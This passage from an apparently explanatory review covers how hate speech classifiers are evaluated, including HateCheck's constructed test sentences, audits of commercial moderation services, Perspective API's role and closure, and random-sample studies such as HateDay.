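Methods that work on one dataset may fail on another. Kennedy and colleagues' penalty, which acts on a list of words, maintained or improved recall on Gab. When Halevy and colleagues applied it to their combined hate speech data, the classifier missed more than 70% of hateful tweets in Standard American English, up from 53%, and F1 fell from 52 to below 40. On the combined toxicity data, the classifier trained with the penalty flagged more harmless AAE tweets than the one trained without it. Whether a classifier relies too much on the listed words depends on how the posts were collected.

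### How often researchers test for bias

Many studies of hate speech detection do not test for bias thoroughly enough to reveal such problems. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Iftikhar and Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 20 of the studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, though those published after 2022 were about twice as likely to report one as earlier studies. Only 17 fully addressed implicit hate, which a classifier can easily miss when developers make it more lenient.

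## Tests with constructed sentences

Test sets of real posts often contain few of the cases where bias shows, and a wrong answer on one can have several causes. Researchers can avoid both problems by writing the test sentences themselves. Functional testing, a method from software engineering, checks a program one ability at a time by giving it inputs with known right answers. For hate speech, each test is a set of short sentences that isolate one ability, such as recognising that a speaker is rejecting an insult. If a classifier fails on these sentences but handles other kinds correctly, the tester knows which ability it lacks.

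### HateCheck

The best-known set of such tests is *HateCheck*. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) started with 59 candidate abilities, drawn from earlier research and interviews with 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems punish people who quote a hateful post to condemn it, so the team included two tests for counter-speech. They dropped abilities with no consensus on the right answer, such as judging humour, and any that needed context beyond a single text. That left 29 tests, 18 for kinds of hate and 11 for harmless sentences that resemble hate.

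The tests rely mostly on contrasts between similar sentences, as in these three pairs. The pizza example comes from *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), and the others follow HateCheck's templates.

| Ability | Hateful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the sentiment | "I hate immigrants" | "I love immigrants" |
| Noticing the target | "I hate women" | "I hate pizza" |
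| Recognising counter-speech | "Muslims are disgusting" | "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting" |

A classifier that flags any sentence containing the word "hate" correctly separates "I hate immigrants" from "I love immigrants", but it also flags a harmless sentence about hating pizza. If the classifier instead flags identity terms, it correctly passes the pizza sentence but wrongly flags "I love immigrants" and counter-speech that mentions those terms.

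Most of HateCheck's sentences come from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]", which the team filled in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five of ten trained annotators then checked each of the 3,901 sentences. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of them. The team removed the other 22 sentences and, to keep the number of sentences equal across groups, everything else from the same templates, which left 3,728 sentences.

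The tests covered two BERT classifiers, one trained on the Davidson dataset and one on the Founta dataset, and two commercial systems, Perspective API and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of sentences each classified correctly.

| Test | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion ("I hate ...") | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Negated hate ("No ... deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
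| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| All hateful sentences | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless sentences | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

The three systems that caught most of the hate failed badly on harmless sentences that negate hateful statements. SiftNinja scored very well on these only because it flagged few sentences of any kind, so a score on harmless sentences means little without the score on their hateful counterparts.

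The tests also showed that accuracy differed between groups. The Davidson classifier got 35% of the template sentences about women right, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. It labeled 17 of 19 reclaimed uses of the N-word as not hateful, but none of the 32 reclaimed uses of two homophobic slurs. Both results fit its training data, whose annotators tended to treat sexist terms as merely offensive and homophobic ones as hateful. Röttger and colleagues warn that their tests give only indirect evidence about causes. But their two BERT classifiers had the same architecture, so the differences between them point to the training data.

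### Other languages and machine-written tests

For *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), native speakers wrote 36,582 test sentences in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin. They adapted the English sentences instead of translating them word for word, since slurs and idioms rarely translate directly. They left out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of the languages, so the tests cannot detect over-blocking of reclaimed slurs.

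The team trained a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. The model had an F1 score of 84.7 on ordinary Spanish test posts but only 69.5 on the Spanish HateCheck sentences. In Hindi, for which it had no hate speech training data, it correctly classified 10% of the negated hateful statements. Its best result on that test in any language was 44%, in Mandarin.

Templates are easy to fill in, but people rarely write sentences as plain as "I hate women". For *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) had GPT-3.5 write more natural sentences and used a second language model to filter them. For negated hate, the filter checked that a sentence contained a negation, then deleted the negating words and checked that the rest was hateful. Overall, the filter kept 4,731 of 5,874 sentences. In a sample checked by people, about 93% of the kept sentences had the right label, and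 an expert judged that 89% tested the intended ability.

The new sentences revealed faults that the templates had not. HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, did worse on them than on the templates in 10 of the 13 tests for hate. It missed, for example, a question about why women bother with education when they should be looking for a husband. Many of the generated sentences were similarly implicit, without slurs or swearing.

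GPT-3.5 could not write plausible reclaimed slurs, though. One attempt, "I love being a proud trans individual!", contains no slur. The collection also includes a call to eradicate heterosexuals that is labelled "non-hateful", apparently because the prompt had asked for abuse of an unprotected group. Sexual orientation is a protected characteristic under HateCheck's definition, so a classifier that correctly flags this sentence would be marked wrong.

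*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) reported more serious problems with machine-written tests in Southeast Asian languages. Native speakers judged that the sentences tested the intended function only 47% of the time in Indonesian and 70% in Thai. When a sentence doesn't test the intended function, a model's failure on it no longer has a known cause, and identifying the cause is the purpose of the test. On translated templates that native speakers had checked, the best model, OpenAI's o3, had F1 scores between 80 and 89 in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The models in general still had difficulty with counter-speech and negation.

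### Seven systems and 125 groups

HateCheck compares a system's answers with agreed labels. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, instead compared systems with each other. They assembled each hateful sentence from four parts:

- "all" or "some"
- one of 125 groups, from Christians and women to Ivy League students and anti-vaxxers, including slurs for some groups
- one of 54 hateful phrases, such as "are a drain on the system" (the paper says 55, but its totals fit 54)
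- no ending, or one of 70 endings that range from a vague call to act to a call for violence

All the combinations make 2 × 125 × 54 × 71 = 958,500 sentences, or 7,668 about each group. Fasching and Lelkes added nearly 380,000 positive and neutral sentences to test for over-blocking.

The seven systems were OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Perspective API, and four language models that newer ones have since replaced (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). The average score for the hateful sentences was lowest for Perspective (0.51) and GPT-4o (0.57) and highest for Mistral's moderation service (0.94). The averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 for sentences about Christians and from 0.42 to 0.94 for sentences about "woke people".

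These gaps are hard to interpret because the scores measure different things. The language models rated each sentence's hatefulness from 1 to 10, while the moderation services returned a confidence score for whether it broke a rule. Two systems could flag the same sentences and still have very different averages. Prompt wording is a less likely explanation for the gaps. In a trial with ten prompts, each language model gave very consistent answers across the prompts (alpha above 0.9), but the models still disagreed with one another.

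The next table shows how the scores varied by type of group. A larger standard deviation means less consistent scores.

| Type of group | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Gender | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Race | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Religion | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Class | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Education | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Interest groups | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The scores were least consistent for groups that hate speech rules mostly do not cover, such as graduate students and animal rights activists, which weakens Fasching and Lelkes's interpretation of the inconsistency as unequal protection. The prompt did not define hate speech, so it left open whether an insult to graduate students counts. The wide range of scores for Christians is more worrying, since nearly every definition includes religion.

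The language models also gave a yes-or-no verdict with each score, so Fasching and Lelkes could estimate the score at which the verdict changed to "hateful". For Mistral Large, this score was about 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. Its figure for slurs is less reliable because it often refused to score sentences that contained them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the score fell almost to zero for the worst slurs, because they flagged nearly every sentence that contained one. A platform that ignored the verdicts and applied a single threshold to the scores would therefore classify sentences about some groups differently from the model.

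The moderation services used fixed thresholds, which the researchers estimated at 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.63 for Mistral, but the scores could still favour some groups.

The systems disagreed most about praise that contained a slur, as in "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was one against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored such sentences between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. It is not obvious which is right, and the study has no human labels to compare them with. The researchers were planning to compare the scores with people's judgments, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

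### Current models

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), a later and smaller study, also examines how models treat identical sentences about different groups. It ran HateCheck in September 2026 on four current language models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Averaged over hateful and harmless sentences, all four were 95% to 97% accurate. MiniMax's most visible weakness was counter-speech that quotes hate, but it still classified 84% of those sentences correctly, compared with 16% for Perspective in 2020.

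Some models with high accuracy still treated groups unequally. For each hateful template, Wang and Song took a model's error on the sentence about one group (1 for a miss, 0 otherwise) and subtracted its average error on the same sentence about the other six. The result for women was therefore 1 if a model missed only the sentence about women, and 0 if it missed all seven. Averaged over 325 templates, Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same hate against other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek, 1.6 for GLM and close to zero for MiniMax.

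The models had to give a reason for each answer. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as hostility to a group. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The two sentences can also arguably be read differently, since "women like you" is a common phrase in personal quarrels. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which clearly targets women as a group.

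Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt did not eliminate the gap, although the definition explicitly protects people on the basis of sex. Hy4's excess for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. Its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition lists national origin but not immigration status, and the model applied it literally. Platforms that moderate with written policies could have the same problem if their lists of protected groups are incomplete.

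Comparisons between groups can also mislead when the test sentences differ. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors were on sentences with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On templates that all seven groups share, the error rate for Black people was 3.6 points higher.

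Smaller models are cheaper to run on millions of posts but can be much worse at particular tasks. In a bachelor's thesis, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on HateCheck with seven definitions of hate speech. Overall accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%, but accuracy on counter-speech that quotes hate was 3% with a basic definition and 34% with one modelled on Reddit's policy.

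### Artificial dialect

None of HateCheck's 29 tests covers African American English (AAE) or any other dialect. *FuzzE* (Rios, 2020) presents a tool for estimating how fairly a classifier treats AAE when the developer has test posts only in Standard American English. The tool uses artificial AAE versions of those posts. Its estimates correlated only moderately with results on real AAE text.

One likely reason is that artificial dialect is easy to get wrong. Habitual "be" describes something that happens regularly, so a program that turns "He is at the office right now" into "He be at the office right now" produces a sentence AAE speakers would not say. A classifier's output for that sentence reveals little about how it treats those speakers. Adding too many slurs and slang words would exaggerate the bias, while changing only a few words could hide it. Language models may not do much better,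 because they tend to drift back to Standard American English. A safer method would be to have AAE speakers write or check both versions, as native speakers did for the multilingual tests.

### From test sentences to real posts

Constructed sentences are good for finding specific faults, and developers can rerun the same test to check whether an update has fixed them. These tests cannot measure how often a fault affects users. About 69% of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, compared with perhaps 1% of posts on a platform, and the number of sentences for each ability reflects the test's design. A classifier could get all 173 counter-speech sentences that quote hate wrong and lose less than five percentage points of overall accuracy.

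Only 127 sentences, or 3%, are ordinary insults against individuals or unprotected groups such as artists, so these are also scarce. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that such offensive but not hateful posts were the main source of false alarms on real Twitter data.

Even the results for a single ability rest on less evidence than the number of test sentences suggests. The 133 sentences with negated hate appear to come from 19 templates, each repeated for seven groups. A classifier that handles those templates may fail on another, and Röttger and colleagues caution that a good score shows only that the classifier lacks a particular weakness.

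HateCheck's sentences also lack an author and a surrounding conversation, though constructed tests can include some context. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, Davidson (2025) varied the slurs and the author's apparent identity in simulated social media posts, then compared models' evaluations with people's. Some models responded especially strongly to visual signs of the author's identity. This could help them recognise reclaimed slurs but could also lead them to judge people by appearance.

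Public tests lose value once developers train on them. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) deliberately trained a classifier on part of HateCheck, leaving out some abilities and groups to see whether the training would carry over to them. Accuracy improved on the parts they had left out but fell on ordinary hate speech data. The classifier had partly learned the style of the test, so its higher HateCheck score did not show that it had improved overall.

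Developers can also train a model on the test by accident, because HateCheck's sentences have been online for years and language models learn from web text. This may explain some of the high accuracy of current models, but it would not explain why Hy4 and DeepSeek miss hate against women, since the correct labels for those sentences were online too.

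## Audits of commercial moderation services

Many websites use a moderation service run by a large technology company instead of building their own classifier. Outsiders can test such a service through a black-box audit, in which they send it posts and study the scores it returns, but they can't see its training data or retrain it to find out why it errs. The largest published black-box audit is *Lost in Moderation*, in which Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and to Perspective API between March and August 2024.

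### How to audit a service that returns only scores

An auditor needs posts that already have labels. Hartmann and colleagues used four public datasets:

- Civil Comments: 50,000 fairly long online comments
- HateXplain: 14,000 short posts, many of them explicit
- Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC): 33,000 real posts, with a focus on stereotypes and implicit hate
- ToxiGen: 7,800 statements about social groups, many machine-written and few containing slurs

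They describe all four as half hateful and half harmless, although their results for HateXplain imply that about 59% of its posts counted as hateful.

An auditor has to turn several scores into one decision. OpenAI's service returns separate scores for hate, harassment, violence and other categories, and Google's also scores topics such as health and religion. Hartmann and colleagues chose the categories that best matched each dataset's labels and used the highest score among them. This makes the services comparable, but some apparent errors will be cases where the company and the dataset's creators define hate differently.

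Rate limits and fees restrict how much outsiders can test. Perspective accepted one query per second, and Google charged for every 100 characters. European law gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that this access did not extend to Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method for auditing language models for fairness with fewer queries.

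### Opposite errors

The table gives the share of harmless posts each service flagged, then the share of hateful posts it missed. It omits OpenAI's result on ToxiGen because the published error rates and accuracy contradict each other.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
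| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | omitted |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

On Civil Comments, Google's service missed almost no hate but flagged more than half of the harmless comments. Perspective missed three quarters of the hate on ToxiGen, though it flagged almost no harmless text. If a website had deleted everything above the audit's threshold, the kind of errors it made would have depended heavily on which company's service it used.

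Part of the difference comes from the threshold. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, compared with 0.79 for Amazon, so it was slightly more reliable at ranking hateful statements above harmless ones, even though it missed far more hateful statements. Most of its scores for hateful statements were below the threshold, and a lower threshold would have caught many more. Google had a more serious problem on Civil Comments, where its AUC was only 0.67, compared with 0.97 for both Amazon and Perspective. Changing its threshold would mostly have exchanged one kind of error for the other.

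Error rates depend just as much on the dataset. Perspective flagged 1.2% of the harmless statements in ToxiGen but 42.3% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, probably because more of the HateXplain posts contain slurs or swear words. The services generally flagged too many harmless texts in datasets of explicit hate and missed too many hateful texts in datasets of implicit hate.

A service may also do well on a dataset because its developers trained on it. Jigsaw reported AUC scores of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own test data. The audit found 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other datasets. *Watching the Watchers*, a 2024 pilot of the audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, suggested that Amazon had probably trained on Jigsaw's data too, because its result on that data was nearly perfect, with a reported AUC of 0.92. This is plausible,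 but Amazon doesn't disclose its training data, so outsiders can't check.

### Why these figures do not give precision in a real feed

About 92% of the Civil Comments posts that Amazon flagged were hateful. If 0.7% of posts were hateful, as in the earlier example of a large platform, the same error rates would lower this precision to 8%. Perspective's precision on ToxiGen would fall from 95% to 13%, and Google's on Civil Comments from 63% to about 1%.

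These lower figures aren't forecasts either, because they correct for the share of hateful posts but are still based on the assumption that harmless posts in a feed are as hard to classify as those in the datasets. Most posts in a feed are about everyday subjects such as lunch, football or the weather, and a service should rarely flag them. Its false positive rate is therefore probably lower there than in the audit, and its precision higher. The operator has to label posts from its own feed to find out how much higher.

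### Differences between groups

Hartmann and colleagues compared eight target groups using pinned AUC, which its inventors abandoned because it depends on each group's share of toxic posts. The researchers reduced this problem by balancing hateful and harmless posts within each group. The table gives the scores out of 100 for six of the groups on ToxiGen.

| Service | Women | Muslims | Jewish people | Black people | LGBTQIA+ people | Disabled people |
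|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 86 | 75 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 80 |
| Google | 76 | 50 | 49 | 66 | 57 | 41 |
| Microsoft | 71 | 61 | 64 | 66 | 49 | 68 |
| OpenAI | 82 | 85 | 86 | 87 | 86 | 93 |
| Perspective | 90 | 86 | 81 | 75 | 73 | 82 |

Four services here were most accurate for women. OpenAI's had its lowest score for women, which is an exception to Hartmann and colleagues' statement that moderation was consistently most accurate for them. The comparison includes only 202 statements about women. LGBTQIA+ people scored lower than women with every service except OpenAI's. On Civil Comments, LGBTQIA+ people also had the lowest score of any group with Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective.

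A low AUC doesn't show which kind of error a service makes, so the team also compared error rates. The services tended to over-block posts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people but often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people, perhaps because training data contains few examples of such hate.

Google's service had the most extreme result, flagging 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless statements.

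### Swapping identity terms

The second experiment was a swap test. Hartmann and colleagues paired 34 words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, such as "Muslim" with "Christian" and "gay" with "straight", and compared the scores of sentences that differed only in those words. They used 25,738 sentence pairs made from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 made from HateXplain posts.

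"Being Muslim is fun" scored an average of 0.42 across the services, and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. Most marginalised groups got higher scores than their counterparts, though the difference was often small. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores with every service, and "gay" raised them much more than "LGBTQ+" (0.24 compared with 0.05). Amazon's scores rose most for Muslims and Jewish people, but only in harmless sentences. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

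Words for Asian and Latino people usually scored lower than "white". Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the services underestimate hostility to those groups, but the word "white" may itself raise the score. "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, higher than the same sentence with "Black". Some swaps in real posts also changed the meaning. One turned a complaint about Muslim immigration into a complaint about Christian immigration.

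Google's results are hard to reconcile. Its service made many errors on posts about Muslims, yet swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" had little effect. One possible explanation is that the highest score sometimes came from Google's religion category, which both words would trigger. The health category could similarly explain the poor results for disabled people. However, the team reports that the service over-blocked with several different sets of categories, which counts against this explanation. In the pilot, the team also said it couldn't entirely rule out a mistake of its own.

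### Which words drive the score

The third experiment used Shapley values to estimate how much each word contributed to a wrong decision. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a result among the players who produced it. An auditor hides different combinations of words and averages the change in score that each word causes. Suppose "Gay pride" scores 0.6, "gay" alone 0.6, "pride" alone 0.2, and the text with both words hidden 0.1. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.5 if it comes first and by 0.4 if "pride" is already there, so its Shapley value is 0.45. The value for "pride" is 0.05, and the two add up to the total rise of 0.5.

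An 18-word post has 262,144 such combinations, so auditors normally estimate the values from a sample. Even with sampling, this experiment took over a million queries, although Hartmann and colleagues analysed only the errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain.

The words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen included "gay", "Chinese", "Muslim" and "Christians". For Google, 26 of the top 50 such words were identity terms. In the hateful statements that services missed, the influential words were often pleasant ones, such as "lucky", "brave" and "health". These results fit those of the swap test, and together they are good evidence that the services rely too heavily on individual words. But the team didn't analyse correctly classified posts, so the experiment can't show how often the same words helped.

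### Counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and implicit hate

Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by likely cause. The table shows some of the categories as a share of each service's errors.

| Cause | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives: neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
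| False positives: counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| False positives: reclaimed language | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| False negatives: implicit hate | 23% | 24% | 28% | 19% | 24% |
| False negatives: unfamiliar name for a group | 15% | 8% | 9% | 12% | 8% |

These percentages are shares of the sampled errors, not error rates. Perspective's 0% for reclaimed language means that none of its sampled errors fell into that category, not that it handled reclaimed slurs well. On HateCheck, it had classified only 28% of them correctly. The audit therefore shows that all five services sometimes wrongly flag counter-speech, but not what share of it they flag.

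The researchers used the Shapley values to help choose a category, so the table is not independent confirmation that identity terms cause the errors. They also disagreed with some of the dataset labels, judging 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives to be hateful and 7% to 12% of the supposed misses to be harmless. Agreement between the two was moderate to substantial (a kappa of about 0.6).

### Audits of newer systems

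These results describe the services as they were in 2024. Hartmann and colleagues repeated the first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results, but the companies can change their models at any time. OpenAI has since introduced a new model, omni-moderation. Recent audits cover it and several systems that website operators can run themselves, though none repeats the 2024 comparison.

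Chance and Chang tested omni-moderation on their 300 posts with reclaimed or derogatory slurs. Many reclaimed posts got high scores for hate or harassment, while many derogatory posts with a slur against women scored near zero. All the systems they tested agreed poorly with community members, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. Nearly every system did worse than chance on the N-word. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than most of the systems tested.

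A higher F1 score can be misleading on such data. Adding the note about reclaimed language to ShieldGemma's policy raised its F1 for reclaimed posts from 0.45 to 0.64, but it also lowered the scores the model gave to derogatory posts, so a platform could have got much the same effect by raising its threshold for flagging posts.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared general language models with models built for moderation on about 1,400 balanced items from seven safety datasets. Differences in the direction of error were again large:

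| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | 19% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% |

The models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful items of kinds their documentation doesn't cover. Only about 200 items, those from ToxiGen, were about social groups. Many of the others were requests to a chatbot, so the figures measure detection of harmful content in general more than detection of hate speech.

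Hu also found that all six general models were overconfident. A simple correction, temperature scaling, divides the log odds of each answer by a constant fitted to labelled data. It brought confidence 2.8 to 6 times closer to actual accuracy without changing any decision. A platform that weighs the costs of errors, or sends uncertain posts to moderators, could use this correction, but Llama would still have flagged 85% of the harmless items at the same threshold.

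Language models can misapply a written moderation policy even when it is clear. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one narrow rule at a time. One rule prohibited prominent offensive wording but allowed mild, joking or quoted uses. Another prohibited harmful intent, whatever the wording. The models often flagged wording that the first rule allowed and missed hostile intent that the second prohibited. On the Civil Comments dataset, GPT-5.2 caught only 33% of violations of the intent rule, but its accuracy was still 91% because violations were rare.

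The correct answers in this test came mostly from another language model, GPT-4.1. It scored features such as offensive wording and approval of harm, and the researchers converted the scores into labels. People checked a sample of the labels and largely agreed with them. Still, some of the recorded errors may reflect differences in what two language models classify as hostile intent.

Operators can also download models that take a written policy as input. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two that explain their reasoning and that anyone may run under an open licence. Both had an F1 score of 82.9 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, compared with 79.8 for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. The same report notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can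 still do better, and that the gpt-oss-safeguard models can be slow and expensive to run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for subjects that smaller classifiers handle poorly, and for developers with too few examples to train a classifier. These overall scores don't show whether the models treat groups equally. But an auditor can keep a copy of the models and repeat a test years later, which is impossible with a service that changes without notice.

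### Perspective API as a measuring instrument

Many people depended on Perspective, a service they couldn't inspect. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. It was free, fast and available in 18 languages. The New York Times used it to manage comments, and researchers came to use it as a standard measure of toxicity.

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective API, 18 of which were critiques. In the rest, researchers compared it with other classifiers (83 papers) or used it to study online discussion (50), filter training data for language models (29) or evaluate language models (61). In the last three uses, any error in Perspective became an error in the finding or the model.

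Jigsaw loosely defined a toxic comment as one that was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. The annotators' instructions required only one of these conditions. Toxicity can also keep people reading. In one experiment, people spent less time on their feeds when toxic posts were removed. Researchers then used Jigsaw's toxicity score to measure hate speech and political incivility, although Jigsaw had not designed it for either. On tweets by members of the US Congress, no score threshold gave an F1 above 0.33 for incivility.

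Jigsaw did not document who Perspective's annotators were or how they worked. Outsiders could therefore measure Perspective's bias against African American English (AAE), for example, but could not tell whether it came from the choice of annotators, their instructions or the comments they labelled. Jigsaw also did not mention in the published documentation that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text.

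Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving each version a number that researchers could cite. Retraining was reasonable, since slurs and code words change, but it made scores from different years incomparable. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a popular collection of text for testing language models, the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, as about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark. A developer who compared a new model's score with an old published one could have mistaken the effect of Perspective's retraining for an improvement in safety.

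Perspective's biases also affected language models, because Google and others used it to filter toxic text out of training data. It over-flagged African American English, reclaimed slurs and posts about LGBTQIA+ people, so the filtering removed a disproportionate amount of those communities' writing. Models trained on the remaining text may process these communities' language less accurately.

Researchers then often used Perspective to evaluate the results. Some trained a model on Perspective's scores and then tested it against Perspective again. Suppose Perspective wrongly gives a harmless sentence in African American English a toxicity score of 0.8. A model that also calls the sentence toxic is scored as correct, while a model that calls it harmless is scored as wrong. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this circular evaluation rewarded errors instead of exposing them. They support the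 argument with individual studies and their survey, but they have not measured how much bias the practice added to language models.

### Closure and what should replace it

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool, and that the company will not help customers move to another. Once it closes, nobody will be able to use the same model to rerun an old study or score new text.

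To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on these texts, but not to find out how Perspective would have scored others.

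Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a successor. The five technical ones are:

- a citable version for every model, dataset and measure
- a clear statement of what the tool measures and where it stops being valid
- the ability to take context into account, including the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation
- a score that reflects how far people agree, instead of the model's confidence
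- separate test results for each language

The other five concern governance. The tool should be independent of the systems it evaluates, open to inspection, defined together with the affected communities, continuously audited, and funded by several institutions so that none can end it alone.

Some of these requirements conflict with other aims. Recognising reclaimed slurs more reliably requires information about the speaker, which means collecting personal data about people whom abusers already target. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their proposal for the score suits research on how people perceive hate better than it suits moderation. A platform can't determine whether a post breaks its rules from the fact that 60% of people find it hateful.

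They found no existing classifier that meets both of the first two requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherited Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's service has a label that always points to the latest model, so the model used under that label can change. An open-weight model that takes a written policy as input can be fixed to one version, but its results also depend on the policy's wording, which researchers rarely record carefully enough.

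Jigsaw published test data, model descriptions and its own evidence of bias for Perspective, which gave critics far more to examine than other companies did. The long list of Perspective's faults therefore doesn't prove that it was worse than its competitors. Amazon and Microsoft gave customers no guidance on choosing a threshold, while Google told them not to depend on the scores "for reliability or accuracy".

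## Performance on random samples of real posts

A random sample of posts can show how often a flag would be right on a real platform, because it contains hate, swearing and small talk in the proportions people post them. The audits of commercial services could not show this, because about half the posts in their datasets were hateful. A random sample also allows a fair estimate of recall. A platform can estimate its precision by labelling only the posts it flags, but to find the hate it misses, it must also label posts it didn't flag, nearly all of which are harmless.

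In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from an archive of the roughly 375 million posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. They excluded retweets, then drew 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and 20,000 from each of four countries whose users tweet mainly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States).

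Three annotators for each language or country labelled every tweet in their sample as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was final. They had first practised on batches of 100 posts until Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, reached 0.7.

### Why random samples are expensive

Only about 1,700 of the 240,000 tweets (0.7%) were hateful, so the team needed roughly 430 labels for each one it found. Davidson and colleagues, who searched Twitter for listed terms, needed about 60. Even at this scale, some results depend on very few examples, such as the 31 hateful tweets in the Kenyan sample. If a classifier catches 20 of those 31, its measured recall is 65%, but its true recall could plausibly be from 47% to 79%.

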